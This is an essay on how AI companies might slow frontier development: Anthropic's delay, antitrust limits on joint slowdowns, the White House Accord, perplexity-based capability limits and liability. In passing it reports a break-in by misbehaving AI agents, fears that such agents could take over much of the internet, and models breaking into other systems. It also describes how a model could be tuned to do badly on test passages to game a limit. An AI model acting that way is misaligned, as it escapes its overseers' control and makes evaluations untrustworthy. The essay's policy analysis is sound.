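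Mowshowitz likes the recruitment mechanism but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them, and rivals may then overestimate its value in hiring. That overestimate would usually do good, because rivals would adopt more safety practices, but the effect would fade if they noticed that the practices were not bringing in staff.

David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to AI companies setting their own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. In Karpf's view, Amodei's September proposals all favour Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

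Karpf's main example is the proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company and check its safety practices. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. He also predicts that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job with the company. He expects the arrangement to resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose Enron's fraud.

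Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic delayed its training. The delay makes it harder to argue that Amodei asks only for measures that help his company, although the rise in Anthropic's share price means that argument is still possible. The delay doesn't resolve Karpf's point about enforcement, because Anthropic chose its length and will decide when its safeguards are good enough to end it, much as it decided in February to drop its earlier promise to pause.

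The recruitment mechanism may also have put pressure on Anthropic itself. In the months before the delay, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic depends on staff who care about these dangers, so it had a practical reason to show them it was still willing to slow down. If this pressure contributed to the delay, the race to the top works much as Amodei claims, except that critics outside the company set the standard.

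### Did Anthropic slow down alone?

Executives and staff at AI companies say that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. In July 2026 employees of several leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually drew 1,386 signatures. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to Nolan, the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is direct testimony from people who make such decisions, but the claim of competitive pressure also gives them a reason to carry on until governments act.

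In September, Amodei urged every frontier company to behave as if it had caused the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misbehaving agents could take over much of the internet. At the time, however, the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was to admit evaluators. Amodei said limits on the pace of development would need coordination between companies and government support.

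In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept evaluators but would not slow down alone. But the prospectus also gave business reasons for caution. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that models behaving badly inside the company could undermine its safety research, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

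Five weeks later, Anthropic announced its November measures without waiting for its rivals. Taken literally, Mowshowitz's prediction was wrong. But he was writing about slowing the frontier of AI development, and by the AI Futures Project's estimate, the training delay hardly does that. The 14-day wait, an experiment the company can end whenever it likes, is the only measure that directly restricts Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI. In Gan's model, a single lab had to give up almost all its capability research to reduce the risk substantially, and Anthropic has given up far less.

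Anthropic's conduct so far suggests that it will act alone when doing so delays it by a few weeks, but not that it would give up its place among the leaders. In January it will have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to resume pretraining. If they aren't, it will face a harder choice than it did in November, because its rivals may have gained six more weeks on it.

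## Can competing firms stop together?

An AI company can hold back a model on its own without breaking competition law (called antitrust law in the US), but agreeing with a rival that both will hold back may be a crime. Competition law bars rivals from agreeing to compete less, and slowing down together is one way of doing that. The law therefore obstructs the most obvious solution to the two-firm game, in which both companies would earn more if each could rely on the other to finish its safety work.

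### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so American courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between rivals, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, as illegal "per se", meaning judges condemn them without asking whether they did any good. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A company can be fined $100 million or more for a clear violation, and its executives can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers can sue for three times their losses.

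Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit "technical development", a description that fits a joint slowdown in AI fairly well. But companies can defend any agreement, even a serious restriction, if they prove that it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market. Fines for violations can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue.

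In both places, companies remain free to make their own decisions. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI sees this and independently decides to delay its own, American courts generally find no agreement. Firms could therefore pace themselves as Fudenberg and Koh describe, each going slowly as long as it sees the other doing the same. But the firms cannot promise each other anything, and if they exchange confidential plans to reassure each other, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement.

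### Safety as a defence

American courts have been unsympathetic to rivals who say they restricted competition to protect the public. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete for work on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because Congress had already chosen competition and judges could not reconsider "whether competition is good or bad". In 1986 the court ruled against a group of Indiana dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers because, they said, insurers might misread them and deny patients the care they needed.

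Safety can still count under the rule of reason if it makes a product more attractive to buyers or helps them compare products. Protecting third parties generally does not count, because judges weigh effects on competition. The rule of reason therefore excludes much of the harm that is also missing from a company's accounts.

Judges also have reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The companies had presented their joint research as a public service, but the government said they had agreed that none would fit a new device before the others. The companies settled without admitting this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although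 they had the technology to do so. AI companies that share safety research could slip into a similar agreement that none will spend more on safeguards than the others.

European judges have accepted some protective rules. Two long-distance swimmers, banned for taking a steroid, argued that anti-doping rules broke competition law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against them in 2006, holding that such rules are lawful if they serve a legitimate purpose and go no further than necessary. In 2023, in a case about a breakaway football league, the court said that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. Companies defending such an agreement must meet the four conditions.

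A group of washing machine makers met them. The companies, which made more than 90% of the machines sold in Europe, agreed to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. In 1999 the Commission found that the agreement restricted competition and took some cheaper machines off the market, but allowed it. The Commission estimated the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, and the makers could still compete on price and other features. This is the closest precedent for firms stopping together, though it was an easier case than AI would be, because buyers recovered the extra cost through lower electricity bills. People who wait an extra year for a better AI model may never notice that the delay prevented a disaster.

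### Research, tests and release dates

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways AI companies could work together, from telling each other about accidents to pausing jointly when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies even from legal cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to explain what cooperation they would permit. The same year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

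Sharing safety research carries the least legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, have agreed to exchange safety information. An American statute on cooperative research requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government in advance, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. The danger is that researchers will also share commercial plans. For example, an engineer explaining a new safeguard might add that the model will launch in March at half the current price, which a rival could use to avoid competing.

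A common testing standard also falls under the rule of reason, and it can help customers compare products. But companies can write a standard to shut out a competitor. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law. AI companies would face less antitrust risk if newcomers could help write their standard and each company decided for itself how to act on its test results.

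A joint cap on training or release dates is much riskier. Suppose three companies agree that none will release a more capable model before September. That limits what customers can buy, and a prosecutor could call it illegal per se. The companies would reply that the per se rule should not apply to a new kind of safety agreement. Even if they won that point, the engineers' case would bar them from arguing that the public is better off with less competition.

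Companies that agreed to stop together would have a better chance of defending the agreement in Europe, where they could argue that separate action would not achieve the same result. In Gan's example of three labs, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68% if one lab cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 10%, and to 52% if all three do. The companies would still have to show that customers receive a fair share of the benefit and that a less restrictive agreement would not work.

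Lawyers have not settled how American law should treat such a cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says companies can legally do more joint safety work than the argument over exemptions suggests. He is probably right about research and testing, but a joint release date is the hardest case to fit within what the law allows.

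### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged that some ways of coordinating on pace are "legally challenging" and need government support. He suggested a narrow government waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

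Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these products. They argue that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis completed an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the statement on pacing that AI company employees signed in July. The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies slowing down collectively, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

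The claim looks weak on these facts. Saying publicly that the industry should slow down is different from promising a competitor to slow down, and Amodei asked for the government's help in his essay. But even a weak suit can force companies to hand over years of emails, and if the companies later agreed on a timetable, the plaintiffs would have much better evidence.

The government has not encouraged requests for antitrust exemptions. In *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Godoy (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked both Congress and regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated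 slowdown, which is a broader request than the one in Amodei's essay.

Companies can avoid the problem by asking for a law that sets the limit, because obeying a law is not an agreement with rivals. American courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies want a law that hurts their competitors.

### What directors owe shareholders when they join

In the two-firm game with a 10% accident risk, a company that does its safety work while its rival skips it earns 18 on average, compared with 40 if it skips the work too. The directors of an ordinary company would struggle to explain how doing the work alone helps shareholders. If a common rule makes both companies do the work, each earns 50. A director can openly support the rule purely for the shareholders' sake, without the argument about long-term reputation needed to justify delaying alone.

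The gain from 40 to 50 also differs from the profit of a cartel, a group of rivals that agree to restrict competition. Cartel members gain by making customers pay more or accept less. In the game, the whole market is worth 100 with or without the rule, and the companies gain only because they are less likely to destroy it. Real delays are harder to classify. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a director to join, but it would also concern an antitrust lawyer.

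If the agreement is illegal, the directors must refuse it, as the Massey decision on mine safety makes clear. A secret agreement would also be fragile, because no court would enforce it and a company could raise its earnings from 50 to 72 by breaking its promise once its rival is doing the safety work. A board that wants a common rule therefore has a strong reason to ask the legislature for one, and the business judgment rule would protect its decision to spend money on lobbying.

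None of this helps much at a beneficial limit, because shareholders gain nothing from a joint rule if the product causes no accidents. If the product sells well because people enjoy something that slowly harms them, withdrawing it jointly would cost shareholders money. The directors of a public benefit corporation could still support a law against the product, but most companies would have good commercial reasons to oppose one.

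### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump wants the federal government to call all AI "super intelligence".

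The accord has four layers of controls. First, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

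The companies wrote that they were "committed to doing this" and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The accord has no penalties and no requirement to publish the audits. It also sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

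The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, so the companies have taken on some legal risk without getting a limit on how fast they develop the technology.

The board committee could matter more than the lack of penalties suggests. Directors are hard to sue over a danger they never heard about. But if an auditor's report tells the committee that the company's models keep breaking into other people's computers, the members have a written warning of possible lawbreaking. If they knowingly ignored it, they could face an oversight claim like the one a court allowed to proceed in the first Boeing case.

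### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's limits

By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called in writing for regulation of the most capable AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the same five weeks. It was evidently willing to hold back individual models, although it opposed general rules.

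In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

The first three principles would let outsiders see what a company is doing, and the last two would restrict what it does. Inspectors can only report that a company is going too fast unless there is a speed limit to enforce, and enforcing one without inspectors relies on companies to report themselves. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small voluntary version of the fourth principle.

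Altman and Brockman proposed an alternative the same day. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

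Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then:

*perplexity* = e^(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as picking at random from ten words. If the probability rises to one in five, perplexity falls to 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and companies would have to show their safeguards before going below it. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall steadily as companies spend more on pretraining, so a company can predict roughly when it will reach a limit. But models split words into pieces in different ways, so companies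 would need to agree on the units as well as the text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could stop pretraining, move its chips to reinforcement learning and keep building a more dangerous model. It could also game the measure by adjusting a model to predict the test passages badly while working as well as before.

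Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, and nobody thought those models were superintelligent. Perplexity might still be useful as a warning sign, alongside tests of what a model can do and the amount of computing power used to train it.

If Congress enacted Amodei's principles, antitrust would hardly matter because companies would be obeying a law, but the current administration prefers self-policing. Companies could adopt OpenAI's limits without legislation by agreeing on them, but that would be an agreement to cap capability, the kind most likely to violate the Sherman Act.

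### Law, liability and voluntary agreement

| | Binding law | Liability | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | Every company the government can reach | Any company a victim can sue | Companies that sign |
| How a breach comes to light | Inspections, compulsory reports, whistleblowers | A victim traces harm to the company | Auditors, or rivals who notice |
| What a breach costs | Fines, or an order to withdraw the product | Compensation, up to what the company is worth | Reputation |

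Binding law is the only one of these that can stop a reluctant company before anyone is hurt, but the penalty has to be large enough. In the two-firm game, each company gains 22 by skipping the safety work. If the market of 100 stands for $10 billion in profit, that gain is $2.2 billion, and California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect the decision. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion, which by itself is still too little to offset the gain. The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is a stronger threat, because the company could lose the sales that made the risk worthwhile.

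Liability does not require any official to know where the safe limit lies. Each company weighs the damages it might have to pay and decides for itself how careful to be. But liability works poorly when victims cannot prove the cause, and worst when the harm exceeds everything the company owns. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents to account for disasters too large to compensate. Suppose a company's conduct has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected loss of $100 million. If the same conduct has a one in ten chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger, damages of $1 billion after that accident would make the company bear the expected loss in advance. However, a court would need a fairly good estimate of both probabilities, and companies would have more reason to hide small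 accidents.

Voluntary agreements are the quickest to make, and companies can use them to learn which tests and audits work before a legislature makes them compulsory. Of the three, they are the least effective against a company that expects to gain a lot by breaking its word. Gan points out that even when every lab keeps to a common pace, a secret advance still improves a lab's odds of winning. Auditors could make such an advance easier to spot, but the accord sets no speed limit for them to enforce.

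Binding law with inspectors has the best chance of working against a danger as large as the biological weapon in the board's case, and liability gives companies a further reason for care. Voluntary agreement is a reasonable first step for testing and incident reports, but a poor substitute for a legal limit on release, because the companies most willing to sign are not the ones that most need restraining.

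### Who gains, who stays outside and what people lose by waiting

Critics suspect the leading companies of "moat-digging", or wanting rules that protect them from competition. Compliance costs can have this effect. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California did from the main duties under SB 53, but this would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

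Whether a limit on the pace of development protects the leading companies depends on its design. If every company must put the same share of its computing power into research, they all reach each level of capability later but in the same order. If every company must stop at the same level of capability until it has proved its safeguards, those behind can catch up while the leader waits. Leading companies that asked for the second kind of rule would be harder to accuse of trying to shut out competitors. That suspicion is a good reason to have public officials write the rule, but it doesn't justify having no rule.

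Companies and countries outside the rule pose a more difficult problem. After the gene therapy industry called for a moratorium on editing embryos, a start-up announced plans to pursue the technology within six months. American law could bind an American start-up, but not a Chinese laboratory. A rule that delayed American companies by six months would leave them in front if they were nine months ahead, but if they were only four months ahead, they would fall behind a competitor the rule did not cover.

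Amodei therefore combines pacing with safety talks and with limits on exports to China, which are meant to preserve the American lead. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help governments respond to an accident but does not slow AI development. Until there is a limit both countries can verify, an American rule can probably gain months but not years, unless the lead grows. That time would help more against accidents caused by American systems than against misuse, since a criminal can turn to a foreign model.

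Slower development also delays AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a million people would die because a year's delay made new medicines arrive late, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. Companies could easily achieve that if they used the year for safety work that succeeded. A rule that only postpones a release date is hard to defend, because without that work the million people would die and the risk would be no lower.

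People could keep using existing AI models while firms limited capability research. In Gan's model, racing labs use 45% of their computing power to serve customers. A common rule that cut capability research to 10% of computing power would leave 85% for customers, almost twice as much, so existing models could become cheaper or more widely available. This would help people with tasks that existing models can already do, such as keeping accounts, but it would not help a patient who needs a medicine that only a better model could find.
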